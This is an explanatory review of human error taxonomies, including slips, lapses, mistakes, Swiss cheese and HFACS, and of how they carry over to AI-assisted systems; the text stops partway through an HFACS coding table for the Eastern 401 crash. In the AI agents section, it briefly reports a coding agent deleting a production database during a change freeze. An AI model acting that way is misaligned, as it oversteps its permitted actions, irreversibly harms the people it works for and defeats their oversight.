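# Human error taxonomies and their use in designing AI-assisted systems

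## What an error taxonomy is and where the main categories come from

A human error taxonomy sorts people's errors into categories, usually by how the errors came about. Psychologists and engineers built the best-known ones between the early 1980s and 2000, largely with control rooms and cockpits in mind. Accident investigators use them to describe what happened, and designers use them to decide what to change. In this literature, an error is an action or plan that fails to achieve its intended result, where the person did not mean to break a rule. Deliberately breaking a rule is a violation, which most taxonomies separate from errors even when the damage is the same.

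Errors in giving patients medicine can fall into any of the main categories. Keers, Plácido and colleagues (2018), in *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, interviewed 20 nurses in the north-west of England about 26 errors and near misses. One busy nurse gave co-codamol, a compound painkiller, to a man whose prescription had just changed to plain codeine. She had seen the new entry, but he had been on co-codamol since his arrival. This was a slip, because her plan was sound but she did not do what she intended. A newly qualified nurse gave a "when required" medicine too early because she thought the allowance started afresh each calendar day, when she should have counted the hours since the last dose. This was a mistake, because she did what she intended but her plan was wrong. A nurse on an unfamiliar ward gave thyroid medicine to the wrong person after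 identifying the patient by name alone, although the hospital's policy also required the date of birth. The researchers classed this as a violation. Their scheme has no separate category for misperception, but an example would be a nurse who misses a faint decimal point in poor light, reads 0.5 as 5, and measures out the dose she thinks the chart requires.

A designer who knows only that patients received the wrong medicine cannot tell which of these to work on. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), training will not eliminate slips and lapses (a lapse is a failure of memory, such as a forgotten step), since they are common in people who already know the task well. Better design can make them rarer. HSA's *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from the Irish safety authority, lists standardised controls, checklists, independent cross-checks, fewer interruptions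 and alarms. For mistakes, NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, from Australia's offshore energy regulator, recommends ensuring that staff are competent and rules out discipline, since nobody makes a mistake on purpose. The new nurse needed teaching, or a colleague to ask; moving two similar boxes further apart would not have helped her. The missed decimal point calls for clearer print and better light. A reminder to check the date of birth adds little if the nurse already knew the rule, and it would be more useful to find out why the full check did not seem worth the trouble. The match between category and remedy is loose. A second nurse checking the dose might catch any of the four errors, unless she shares the first nurse's misunderstanding.

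### Three levels of behaviour

The idea that different kinds of behaviour produce different kinds of error comes mainly from Jens Rasmussen, of the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Automated plants ran themselves in normal conditions and needed operators mostly for situations nobody had planned for. Designers therefore had to predict how people would act in rare emergencies as well as in daily routine. To help them do this, Rasmussen (1983) distinguished three levels of performance in *Skills, Rules and Knowledge*.

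Skill-based behaviour happens smoothly and without conscious control once a person has formed an intention. Examples are riding a bicycle and pressing tablets out of a packet. People usually cannot describe how they do it. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which they can generally report. The rule may come from experience, instruction or a written procedure. People use knowledge-based behaviour when they have no rule for the situation. They have to make the goal explicit, devise plans and test them, either by trial and error or by reasoning from a mental model of how the system works.

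The labels are easy to misread. Skill-based errors are typical of people who have practised a task until they no longer need to attend to it, so they do not show a lack of skill. People fall back on knowledge-based behaviour when they do not know enough to have a rule.

Rasmussen also argued that people can interpret the same display in different ways. An operator may use the needle of a gauge as a signal to steer by, a sign that triggers a procedure, or a symbol for reasoning about what is happening inside the plant. Moving from signs to symbols is hard, and he illustrated this with testimony from the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. One operator had interpreted a high level on a gauge as the emergency procedure led him to, but the procedure covered only accidents that the designers had foreseen. Another said the crew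 went through several procedures looking for the right one, but no one had written a procedure for their situation.

The boundary between skill-based and rule-based behaviour depends on a person's training and how much attention they are paying. People can also work at more than one level at once, as when a nurse puzzles over an odd prescription while automatically opening packets. A level therefore describes a particular piece of behaviour, not a whole job or a person.

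### Slips, lapses and two kinds of mistake

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, combined Rasmussen's levels with a classification by intention. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter in his book *The Human Contribution*, gives the steps. If the person did not intend to act, the event was an involuntary movement, not an error. If the person intended to act but the action did not go as planned, it was a slip or a lapse. If the action went as planned but missed its goal, the plan was probably at fault, and the error was a mistake. Violations also involve intended actions, and they share a branch with mistakes in Reason's 1990 tree of unsafe acts, which is reproduced in *Types of Error*, a teaching handout from De Montfort University.

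Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level. The American psychologist Donald Norman had already divided slips into subtypes. Mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based. In a rule-based mistake, a person may apply a good rule in the wrong situation, as when a family doctor, during a flu epidemic, takes a feverish child's meningitis for flu. The person may also apply a bad rule. Before the Clapham rail disaster, for example, a technician rewiring a signal box habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. Reason also includes failing to apply a good rule, which he concedes can be both an error and a violation. Knowledge-based mistakes happen in new situations, where a person has to find a solution by reasoning.

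Reason's medical examples show how fine the distinctions can be. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease requires an adjustment, and so makes none, has made a knowledge-based mistake. This last label is debatable, because the junior doctor may have seen nothing unfamiliar in the case and simply followed the ordinary dosing rule, which would look more like misapplying a good rule. Choosing between the two labels would require knowing what the doctor was thinking.

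According to Reason, errors are not random. When attention, memory or knowledge leaves an action incompletely specified, the mind defaults to something frequent and familiar that suits the context. He attributes about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips to strong habits taking over in this way. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker and tried to pass under a low railway bridge, and six people died. The co-codamol error was much the same kind of mistake, but it did no harm. The severity of the outcome depends mostly on the circumstances, so a disaster is not evidence of an equally serious blunder.

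### Accidents as aligned holes

Few errors cause an accident on their own, because most hazardous work has several layers of defence, such as alarms, physical barriers, people who check, and written procedures. In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) compared these layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

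Some of the holes are active failures, the errors and violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Others are latent failures ("latent conditions" in Reason's article), weaknesses that existed before anyone erred. They come from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, though Reason adds that these decisions need not have been wrong at the time. A latent failure can provoke errors, as understaffing does, or leave a lasting gap in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. The nurse who gave a dose too early was the only qualified nurse on duty, with an agitated patient in front of her and no one to ask. Her hospital required two people to check injections and controlled drugs but let a single nurse give most medicines by mouth, so that defence was missing in her case.

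Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reasonably objected that the Swiss cheese model never defines what the holes are, which leaves an investigator with little to look for. Their own scheme, HFACS, names the holes at four levels, from the operator up to the organisation. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, which counts the Swiss cheese model among the chain-of-event models, cautions more generally that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and therefore the results. An investigator who uses the Swiss cheese model expects failed layers, and so will probably find some.

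### Visible form and presumed cause

All the categories so far classify errors by presumed cause. An older and simpler practice classifies them by what an onlooker could see. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarises Alan Swain's distinction between errors of omission, where a person leaves out a required action, and errors of commission, where the person does something incorrect or unnecessary. Erik Hollnagel's longer list, from 1993, includes starting too early or too late, repeating an action, jumping ahead in a sequence, and inserting an unplanned action. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) presents this list alongside Reason's categories and uses Hollnagel's terms from biology, calling the visible form of an error its phenotype and the cause its genotype.

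An analyst can classify an error by form by comparing a record of what the person did with a correct sequence. Classifying it by cause requires knowing what the person intended, knew and perceived, which an analyst can't get directly from a recording. Keers and colleagues therefore used interviews, where earlier studies had relied on observation and incident reports.

Their results show that an error's form reveals little about its cause. Of four wrong doses, two came from slips, one from a rule-based mistake and one from a knowledge-based mistake. Of two omitted doses, one was a slip and the other a knowledge-based mistake. Five medicines went to the wrong patient; the researchers attributed one to a lapse and one to a violation, and assigned no cause to the other three because another member of staff had played the larger part. The numbers are small and depend on what nurses remembered,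 sometimes months later, and were willing to tell. Some labels are also debatable. The wrong-patient lapse involved a nurse who assumed that he and a colleague were talking about the same person, which could equally be called a sound action based on a false belief. But the main point does not depend on any single label. Reason's chapter supports it separately by describing four ways a person can omit a step: the plan never included it, the intention faded from memory, it dropped out during execution, or a check on progress did not reveal the gap.

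According to Bolton, engineers have mostly used classifications by visible form in software that monitors people for errors and in formal models that generate possible errors for testing, while classifications by cause have helped designers understand why errors occur and remove the conditions that make them more likely. Bolton's own taxonomy is meant to connect the two. It identifies where a person departs from a model of the task and what information the person failed to attend to. It covers only slips, because using a model of the correct task means assuming that the person knows how to do it.

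### How the terms correspond

Shappell and Wiegmann's HFACS divides errors into skill-based, decision and perceptual errors. These types are not the same as Rasmussen's three levels. For example, Rasmussen's term "knowledge-based" covers only part of what Shappell and Wiegmann call decision errors.

| What went wrong | Rasmussen's level | Reason's term | Shappell and Wiegmann's term |
|---|---|---|---|
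| Sound plan, wrong action or forgotten step | Skill-based | Slip or lapse | Skill-based error |
| Wrong or bad procedure for the situation | Rule-based | Rule-based mistake | Decision error (procedural) |
| Wrong choice where no ready procedure applied | Knowledge-based | Knowledge-based mistake | Decision error (poor choice or problem solving) |
| Wrong response to a false or degraded perception | None of its own | Often a slip | Perceptual error |
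| Wilful departure from a rule | None of its own | Violation | Violation |

The rows do not match perfectly. Shappell and Wiegmann's skill-based errors include poor technique, such as rough handling of an aircraft, which is neither a slip nor a lapse. The schemes differ most on misperception. Reason classes a train driver's seeing a red signal as green as a slip, caused by a failure of recognition. Shappell and Wiegmann give such errors their own category and insist that the error is the pilot's response to an illusion, not the illusion itself.

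Even specialist reviews confuse the terms. Xiao and colleagues describe lapses as failures of planning, but Reason's chapter classes them with slips, as failures in storing or carrying out an intention. HSE's short definition of an error, an action or decision "which was not intended", fits a slip well enough but not a mistake, where the person intended the action but not the result.

### AI-assisted systems and AI agents

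In an AI-assisted system, a person and an AI system share a task. Often the AI system recommends and the person decides. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teams. In 18 of them, the person accepted or rejected a recommendation and made the final decision. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) formalises this arrangement. For a given case, the model produces a recommendation *y*ₘ, and the person has an independent judgement *y*ₕ and uses both to make a final decision *d*. Developers typically train the model to make *y*ₘ accurate, although the outcome, for a patient for example, depends on *d*.

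Some systems monitor people's work instead of advising them. *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* describes a wearable camera that flags events while hospital staff prepare medicines. Its developers tried it in eight surgical sessions but have not yet measured how well it detects errors. Such a camera can record the visible form of an error, such as which vial someone picks up, but it can't show whether they did so out of habit or because they misunderstood the order.

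An AI agent goes further and acts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, works out with some independence what to do, and then acts in pursuit of goals that a user has set. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree, depending on how much work the system does between points of human involvement. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over longer periods. An agent can be part of an AI-assisted system, but the person's role changes. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out only afterwards. Wang and colleagues note that taxonomies from human factors research locate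 failure in the structure of a person's action. The nurse who reached for the wrong painkiller both formed the plan and departed from it, whereas the founder set the goal and the agent's software produced the steps.

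## Telling slips from mistakes with Norman's scheme

Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, distinguished mistakes, which arise before a person has formed an intention, from slips, which arise afterward. The following year he published a theory of how someone with a good intention can end up doing something else.

### From intention to action

Norman based the theory in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) on schemas, which are organised units of memory. The relevant ones here hold knowledge of how to do something. The intention is the top schema, which Norman called the parent. It activates child schemas for the parts of the action, and these can have children of their own. An active child schema fires only when its trigger conditions are met, either by the previous step or by something the person perceives. The person then performs that part of the action.

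Circumstances need not match a schema's trigger conditions exactly. Norman assumed a trade-off in which a very active schema can fire on a poor match. He described this in words rather than equations because he thought the data did not yet justify more detail.

Norman's main example is the drive home from his university. He only has to intend to go home, and the schemas for braking, steering and following the route fire at the right moments while he talks to a passenger or thinks about something else. To go to the fish store, which lies along almost the same route, he has to set up a new schema that will fire at one particular junction. If that schema is not active enough when he reaches the junction, the schemas for the usual route carry on and he drives home instead.

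### Three sources of slips

Norman sorted slips by the stage at which the process goes wrong: forming the intention, activating the schemas, or triggering them.

Two kinds of slip arise when a person forms an intention. In a mode error, the person misjudges the situation and does something that would have been right in a different one. The name comes from text editors that have one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and could not undo it. Mode errors also happen away from computers, as when a man picked up his ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in". In a description error, the intention is too vague to single out the right object. Someone threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket in another room, because both were open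 containers of about the right size.

Slips seem out of place under this heading, since Norman had defined mistakes as errors in forming an intention. His 1980 report even names misclassifying the situation as a cause of mistakes. In 1981 he set aside errors in goals, decisions and problem-solving, and kept these two types as slips. Calling them slips makes sense if "intention" means the immediate act, because the user of the editor wanted to put a word into the text and that did not happen.

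Faulty activation produces a larger group:

- **Capture errors** occur when a more familiar or more recent routine takes over. A person counting photocopies went from "9, 10" to "Jack, Queen, King" after a spell of playing cards. Driving past the turning for the fish store is another case.
- **Data-driven errors** start with something in the surroundings. A man standing outside a room rang the department secretary to tell her its number, and dialled the room number instead of hers.
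- **Associative errors** start with a link in memory. A speaker recommending a place to see the stars said "Lick Observatory" while picturing the one at Palomar.
- **Loss of activation** means that a schema fades before its work is done. Someone walked to the bedroom, forgot why, went back, and then noticed the dirty glasses that had prompted the trip. People may also skip steps, repeat them or do them in the wrong order. A student at a salad bar, with stray croutons in one hand and a five-dollar bill in the other, put the bill in his mouth.

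In the remaining slips, the schemas were properly active but fired wrongly or not at all. Two can fire together and produce a blend, as when a speaker choosing between "close" and "shut" said "clut". One can fire too early, as when a speaker describing Japanese subjects called them Chinese because the Chinese ones came next. A person can also say or do something they meant only to think, as when a runner silently counting steps answered a stranger's "Good morning" with "Thirty-three". When a schema never fires, the person forgets to do something, such as post a letter or stop at the bank. Norman admitted that some of these omissions could equally be classed as loss of activation.

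### The evidence

Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, including 200 from his own collection. The others included slips gathered by James Reason, two sets of pilot errors and official accident reports. For his own collection, he used only slips that the person or an observer had written down immediately, and he tried to find out what the person had been thinking and how the slip was discovered. The older pilot reports did not meet that standard.

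The collection shows that each kind of slip occurs, but not how often. Norman gave no percentages because he thought they would mislead, since observers choose what to record and do not always agree on what counts as an error. He suggested that reliable counts would need long video recordings and careful transcription. *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals* later gave a rough overall figure. Its 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips in a week, with wide variation between people. Like Norman's collection, diaries miss the slips that people do not notice.

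Norman's test of the theory was also easy to pass, because he illustrated his categories with the same incidents he had used to develop them. He did not report whether a second person would have sorted the incidents the same way. As a stronger check, he proposed provoking slips in the laboratory, which other researchers had already done with slips of the tongue.

Norman argued that most slips have several causes. While chairing a discussion, he said that a paper "tells us nothing of the reputation" of the information, when he meant "representation". He had doubts about the speaker's reputation, and the two words also begin and end alike and are the same part of speech, so the wrong one fitted into the sentence. A coder who has to choose a single cause for such a slip will lose information.

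### Coding a case

An analyst can turn Norman's definitions into three questions, taken in this order:

1. **What did the person intend?** Write down the goal and the specific action as the person would have described them just beforehand. If the person knowingly broke a rule, code a violation and stop.
2. **Did the action match the intention?** If the person did something else, code a slip. If the person forgot a step, code a lapse.
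3. **If the action matched, was the plan right for the situation?** If not, code a mistake. If the plan was right too, look for a cause outside the person's action, such as faulty equipment.

Slips are hard to tell from mistakes using records alone. In *Thinking is Bad*, a paper on spreadsheet errors, Panko (2008) warns that researchers would have to check whether they can reliably tell the two apart in finished spreadsheets. A wrong figure in a cell might be a typing slip, or it might be what the person meant to enter because of a wrong belief.

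A woman means to pour orange juice into an empty glass but pours it into the empty coffee cup beside it. This is easy to classify as a slip because her action did not match her intention. It is a description error because the two containers are similar.

A cook turns an oven to its maximum setting so that it will reach a moderate temperature sooner. He does what he intended, but the plan rests on a false idea of how ovens work, so this is a mistake. If he then forgets to check the temperature, that is a lapse and needs its own code. The case comes from Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), which lists it as a rule-based mistake. Reasoning from a wrong mental model sounds more like a knowledge-based mistake, but the answer to the third question is the same either way.

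Norman classes one of his own recurring errors as both a slip and a mistake. He often kept temporary notes in one window while writing in another, and he would give the command to close the notes when he had finished with them. Sometimes he had forgotten that the window with his writing was still the active one. When a box appeared asking whether to save the contents, he expected it, so he chose not to save, without reading the message, and lost his writing. He codes the command as a memory-lapse slip, because he had forgotten which window was active, and the decision to dismiss the box unread as a mistake. The command could also be coded as a mode error, since it would have been right if the notes had been active. Analysts can handle such cases by dividing the event into separate acts, coding each one, and recording a second cause where the evidence supports it.

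### How people notice their errors

To notice a slip, a person has to compare what happened with what they intended, and Norman argued that this comparison has to be made at the right level. The intention to drive home, for example, cannot be checked directly against the movement of hands on a steering wheel. He therefore proposed that people monitor their actions at several levels at once. In one of his cases, a driver who wanted his passenger to adjust the mirror asked him to adjust the window. When the baffled passenger asked what to do, the driver repeated the request. Norman suggested that the driver was checking his pronunciation, which was correct, and not his choice of word.

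Abigail Sellen collected nearly 600 everyday errors in a diary study to find out how people discover them. Her *Detection of Everyday Errors* distinguishes three broad ways this happens. In action-based detection, people notice that what they are doing is wrong. In outcome-based detection, they notice the result. In detection through limiting functions, something in the situation prevents them from going on, as when a photocopier will not start without a payment card. The woman with the orange juice discovered her slip from its outcome when she later wanted coffee and found the remains of the juice in her cup. Noticing a wrong action does not always stop it. Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, quote someone who put the chain on a door while thinking that they didn't want to do this.

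Lapses are harder to notice than wrong actions because there is no action to see. Mistakes are harder still because the person's actions agree with the plan, so checking the actions carefully only adds confidence in the wrong plan. A wrong diagnosis is also usually reasonable, and the first steps based on it may seem to help. Norman's family once drove towards Las Vegas for nearly two hours, believing they were on the road to a ski resort. They saw more and more casino billboards but assumed that Las Vegas advertised far from the city.

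Panko's figures for spreadsheets show a similar pattern. He estimates that people find 85 to 99 per cent of slips and lapses, 40 to 60 per cent of errors in formulas, and almost none of the errors in the overall model. His categories do not exactly match Norman's, since a formula error can come from faulty reasoning or from expressing sound reasoning incorrectly. He also calls the numbers rough, but the gap between the first group and the last is still very large.

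### Design remedies

Norman used his classification to derive advice for designers in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983). O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, an extract from a design textbook, lists his main rules, including the general one that people will make errors and systems should be insensitive to them. The table combines those rules with advice from his 2013 book.

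| Error | What makes it likely | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mode error | The device does not make its current state obvious | Remove modes, or make the current one conspicuous |
| Description error | Controls or containers look alike | Give them different shapes, colours or positions |
| Capture error | Two procedures begin with the same steps | Make the procedures differ from the start |
| Lapse | An interruption, or a step left over once the goal is reached | Give reminders, or make the step a condition of getting the result |
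| Any slip | The person cannot see or reverse what they have done | Show the action and its result, and provide an undo command |

The advice on lapses grew partly out of a study of an office photocopier that Norman described in 1980. People had to insert a plastic card to use it. They often left the card in the slot, and sometimes left the original on the glass. They did so because, as Norman's analysis of the steps shows, the machine would make copies whether or not anyone removed either item afterwards. Many cash machines avoid the problem by returning the card before they release the money. People can still forget the cash, but they are less likely to because it is what they came for.

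Undo is useful because the designer doesn't have to predict the slip. Confirmation boxes are less reliable. If Norman types Command-W instead of Shift-W at the start of a sentence, the box for closing the window surprises him, so he cancels. If he meant to close a window but has the wrong one active, he expects the box and confirms without checking which window will close. He recommends making the affected item more prominent and secretly keeping a copy of whatever the person discards.

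A system can also check whether a request is sensible. Someone sending $1,000 to South Korea might enter the amount in won, about a million, in the dollar field. A bank's software could compare the amount with the customer's usual transfers and flag it. Norman made a broader version of this argument after the loss of Phobos 1, a Soviet Mars probe. A controller had left one letter out of a series of commands, and the result happened to start a test sequence meant only for use on the ground. Norman argued that blaming the controller did not fix the fault. Engineers routinely protect signals from electrical noise with codes that detect and correct errors, and he argued that they should protect commands from human error in the same way.

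Norman offers fewer remedies for mistakes than for slips. It helps to show the system's state clearly, explain well how the system works, and prompt people to consider other interpretations. But people cannot question every decision and still get their work done, and he concedes that the problem has no obvious solution.

### An experiment on mode errors

In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) found that making the mode visible may not be the best remedy for mode errors. They asked 12 experts and 12 novices to insert text into a document using a simplified version of vi, an editor with separate modes for typing and for moving around. Every few seconds, a second computer interrupted them with a small task. Participants changed mode either with keys or by holding down a foot pedal while they typed. In half the conditions, the screen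 also turned dark pink in typing mode.

Both the pedal and the colour reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect, accounting for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in errors, against 4 to 5 per cent for the colour. The pedal, but not the colour, also helped people return to their editing faster after an interruption. For experts who already had the pedal, adding the colour did not reduce errors further.

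A second experiment, with 15 experts, tested whether the benefit came from using a foot. It added a pedal that people pressed once to enter typing mode and again to leave it. This pedal led to more errors than the one they held down, and on the stricter of two ways of counting, it was no better than the keyboard. Sellen and her co-authors concluded that people keep track of a mode best when they have to maintain it themselves. The task was artificial. A pedal would also be awkward with a laptop on an aeroplane, but the Shift key on any keyboard likewise keeps its mode on only while it is held down.

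The researchers counted errors in two ways because some keystrokes were hard to classify. Experts often pressed the escape key when they were already out of typing mode, which might show confusion about the mode or a habit of making sure they had left it. When the researchers counted these keystrokes as errors, people did make fewer errors with the press-once pedal than with the keyboard.

The first experiment also bears on Norman's view that skilled people make more slips than beginners. He called this a suspicion in 1980, but by 2013 he stated it as a general tendency. The experts made more mode errors than the novices on average, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. As another explanation, the researchers suggested that experts have less reason to be careful because they can correct errors so easily.

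### How Norman revised the categories

Norman later shortened his list of slips. *Designing Everyday Things* (Abowd, 2007), a set of lecture slides based on the earlier edition of Norman's book, gives six types: capture, description, data-driven, associative, loss of activation and mode errors. The 2013 edition divides slips into action-based slips and memory lapses, and describes only three action-based types in detail: capture, description-similarity and mode errors. Norman still considered the other types valid but dropped many of them because they had little or no bearing on design.

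Norman also divided mistakes into three types: rule-based, knowledge-based and memory-lapse. The first two follow Rasmussen. The third is Norman's own variation and covers cases where a person forgets the goal, the plan or an earlier assessment of the situation. His example is a mechanic who was distracted and never finished tracing a fault, one of the errors that led to an airliner's emergency landing in 1983. In Reason's scheme, forgetting to finish a job is a lapse and belongs with slips.

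The new definitions are not entirely consistent. *The Design of Everyday Things* first defines a rule-based mistake as choosing the wrong course of action after a correct diagnosis, and assigns misdiagnosis to knowledge-based mistakes. Ten pages later, it lists misreading the situation as the first way to make a rule-based mistake. Rasmussen's test is easier to apply because it depends only on whether the person was following a known rule or working out what to do without one. Analysts who use Norman's later categories need to agree on a definition before they start, or they may label the same mistake differently.

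## Coding an accident with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System

Norman's scheme deals with what one person did. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) also covers that person's condition, their supervisors and their organisation. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it to name the holes in Reason's Swiss cheese model. Researchers already attributed 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents at least partly to human error. Shappell and Wiegmann compared ending an investigation at "human error" to telling patients they are "sick" without finding out what is wrong.

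An early version of the HFACS categories drew on US Naval Safety Center records of more than 300 naval aviation accidents. The categories were then refined with data from the US Army and Air Force and from two civil agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). By 2000, analysts had applied HFACS to about 1,000 military aviation accidents.

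### The four levels

An analyst works backwards from the accident through four levels. Unsafe acts are Reason's active failures, and the other levels hold mostly latent failures.

| Level | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors, routine violations, exceptional violations | A pilot misses a step in an emergency procedure |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states, adverse physiological states, physical or mental limitations, crew resource mismanagement, personal readiness, physical environment, technological environment | The two pilots do not share information |
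| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations | A supervisor sends two inexperienced pilots into bad weather at night |
| Organisational influences | Resource management, organisational climate, operational process | Senior managers cut the training budget |

The examples could describe a single accident if read from the bottom up. The cut leaves the supervisor with poorly trained pilots, who coordinate badly and then make an error under pressure.

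Most of the preconditions concern the operator. Adverse mental states include fatigue, distraction and overconfidence, and adverse physiological states include illness and disorientation. Limitations arise when the task demands more than the person can do, such as seeing a power line in the dark. Crew resource mismanagement means poor communication or teamwork, within the crew or with people on the ground. Personal readiness covers preparation for duty. Shappell and Wiegmann code breaking the rules on drinking before a flight under personal readiness rather than as a violation, because it usually happens outside the cockpit and may have no immediate effect.

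The two environmental categories came later. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2005) describes the physical environment as including weather, terrain, lighting and heat. The technological environment includes controls, displays, checklists and automation. In a classic case, the controls for the wing flaps and the landing gear were so alike that pilots often raised the gear while still on the ground.

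At the supervisory level, the main difficulty is distinguishing a failure to correct a known problem from a supervisory violation. Supervisors who let a pilot go on flying recklessly have failed to correct a problem, whereas those who let someone fly without a current licence have broken a rule themselves. Another category at this level, planned inappropriate operations, covers schedules or crew pairings that create unacceptable risk. Shappell and Wiegmann's example is an airliner that crashed into the Potomac River in 1982, after the captain had repeatedly dismissed the first officer's doubts about the engine readings. They suggest that whoever paired the two men may have been equally responsible, but acknowledge that the accident report did not specifically address this.

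### Three types of error

**Skill-based errors** include failures of attention, such as moving the wrong switch or ceasing to scan the instruments, and failures of memory, such as forgetting a checklist item. The rest are errors of technique. Two pilots with the same training and experience can fly differently, one smoothly and the other abruptly, and an abrupt style can cause trouble in some situations. Shappell and Wiegmann attribute these differences partly to aptitude and personality, and therefore consider errors of technique hard to prevent.

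**Decision errors** are what Norman and Reason call mistakes. They also come in three kinds:

- In a *procedural error*, the pilot misreads the situation and applies the wrong procedure, for example after an engine fails on take-off.
- In a *choice error*, no single procedure applies and the pilot picks badly among several options. A pilot who meets a line of thunderstorms on the way home can fly around it, land elsewhere or try to get through quickly.
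- In a *problem-solving error*, the pilot has neither a procedure nor a set of options and has to invent a solution, often with very little time. Pilots rarely have to do this, but they go wrong more often when they do.

**Perceptual errors** usually happen when the senses get too little information. On a night approach over a dark lake, for example, pilots tend to feel that they are higher than they are. The analyst has to code the illusion as an adverse physiological state, which is a precondition, and code only the pilot's response, such as descending too early, as the perceptual error. A pilot who has the same illusion but trusts the altimeter has made no error.

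This rule matters for prevention because, as Shappell and colleagues point out, people can't control whether they become disoriented, but pilots can learn to rely on their instruments. The rule leaves the boundary with skill-based errors unclear. A pilot who descends too early because of an illusion has often also stopped checking the altimeter, which on its own would be a skill-based error. An analyst may need to record both errors.

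### Two types of violation

A routine violation is a habit that those in charge tolerate. Shappell and Wiegmann compare it to driving at 64 mph in a 55 mph zone, where the police rarely stop anyone for going less than 10 over the limit. An exceptional violation is out of character for the person, and management does not condone it. Driving at 105 mph in the same zone would be an example. The distinction depends on the person's usual behavior and management's tolerance rather than on how extreme the act is, so if a pilot flew under bridges every week and the squadron commander tolerated it, the violation would be routine.

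When analysts find a routine violation, they must look further up the chain of command for the people who are not enforcing the rule, because a violation is by definition routine only if someone in authority tolerates it. They may then add a supervisory code if there is evidence that the supervisors knew. Shappell and Wiegmann say that failing to enforce a rule can arguably count as a supervisory violation in itself.

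To tell routine violations from exceptional ones, an analyst has to know how the person usually behaved and what their supervisors tolerated. Accident reports often leave this out. When Shappell and colleagues coded civil aviation accidents from finished reports, they dropped the distinction and counted all violations together.

### The coding procedure

The US armed services use their own version of HFACS, and their instructions are in Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data*. Combined with the method that Shappell and colleagues used for finished reports, they give a procedure of four steps:

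1. **Extract the causal factors.** List every event and condition that helped to cause the accident, and how each affected the others, before looking at any codes. When working from someone else's report, use only the causes that its investigators identified.
2. **Choose a level.** Something the operator did is an unsafe act. The operator's condition, surroundings or teamwork is a precondition. Decisions by direct supervisors belong to the third level, and decisions by senior management to the fourth.
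3. **Choose a category.** For an unsafe act, first ask whether the person knowingly broke a rule. If not, ask whether practised behaviour went wrong, the plan was unsuitable, or the person responded to a false perception.
4. **Record the evidence.** Write a sentence linking the code to a fact in the report. According to Naval Safety Command, a code that is hard to support in this way probably does not apply.

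There is no minimum or maximum number of codes. Naval Safety Command advises analysts who get stuck on a code to mark it, move on and come back later.

The rule against adding causes keeps coders from speculating, but it also means the coding can't be better than the original investigation. A coder working only from the causes in the accident report would not be allowed to add Shappell and Wiegmann's suggestion about the crew in the Potomac crash.

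### A worked example: the 1972 Everglades crash

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973) gives a timed account of the crash of Eastern Flight 401. On the night of 29 December 1972, the airliner was about to land at Miami when the green light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades. At 23:36 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer took out the light fitting and jammed it while trying to put it back. The captain sent the second officer into a bay below the flight deck to check the wheel through an optical sight.

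At 23:37:24 the aircraft dropped 100 feet and levelled off. The two pilots kept working on the light. At 23:40:38 a half-second tone sounded in the cockpit, signalling that the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it. A minute later, an air traffic controller who had seen a reading of 900 feet on his radar asked how things were "comin' along". The crew asked to return to the airport and began to turn. At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft hit the ground seven seconds later. The crash killed 94 passengers and 5 crew members, and two survivors later died of their injuries. The nose wheel had been locked down all along, but both bulbs in the light had burnt out.

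FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later account of the crash, adds details about the equipment and the airline. An analyst could code the two accounts like this:

| Causal factor | Level and category | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The pilots did not monitor their altitude | Unsafe act: skill-based error (attention) | Nobody reacted to the tone, and the first officer questioned the altitude only 87 seconds later |
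| The captain may have released the autopilot's altitude hold by accident | Unsafe act: skill-based error (unintended use of a control); provisional | The aircraft first dropped just after he had told the second officer to go below |
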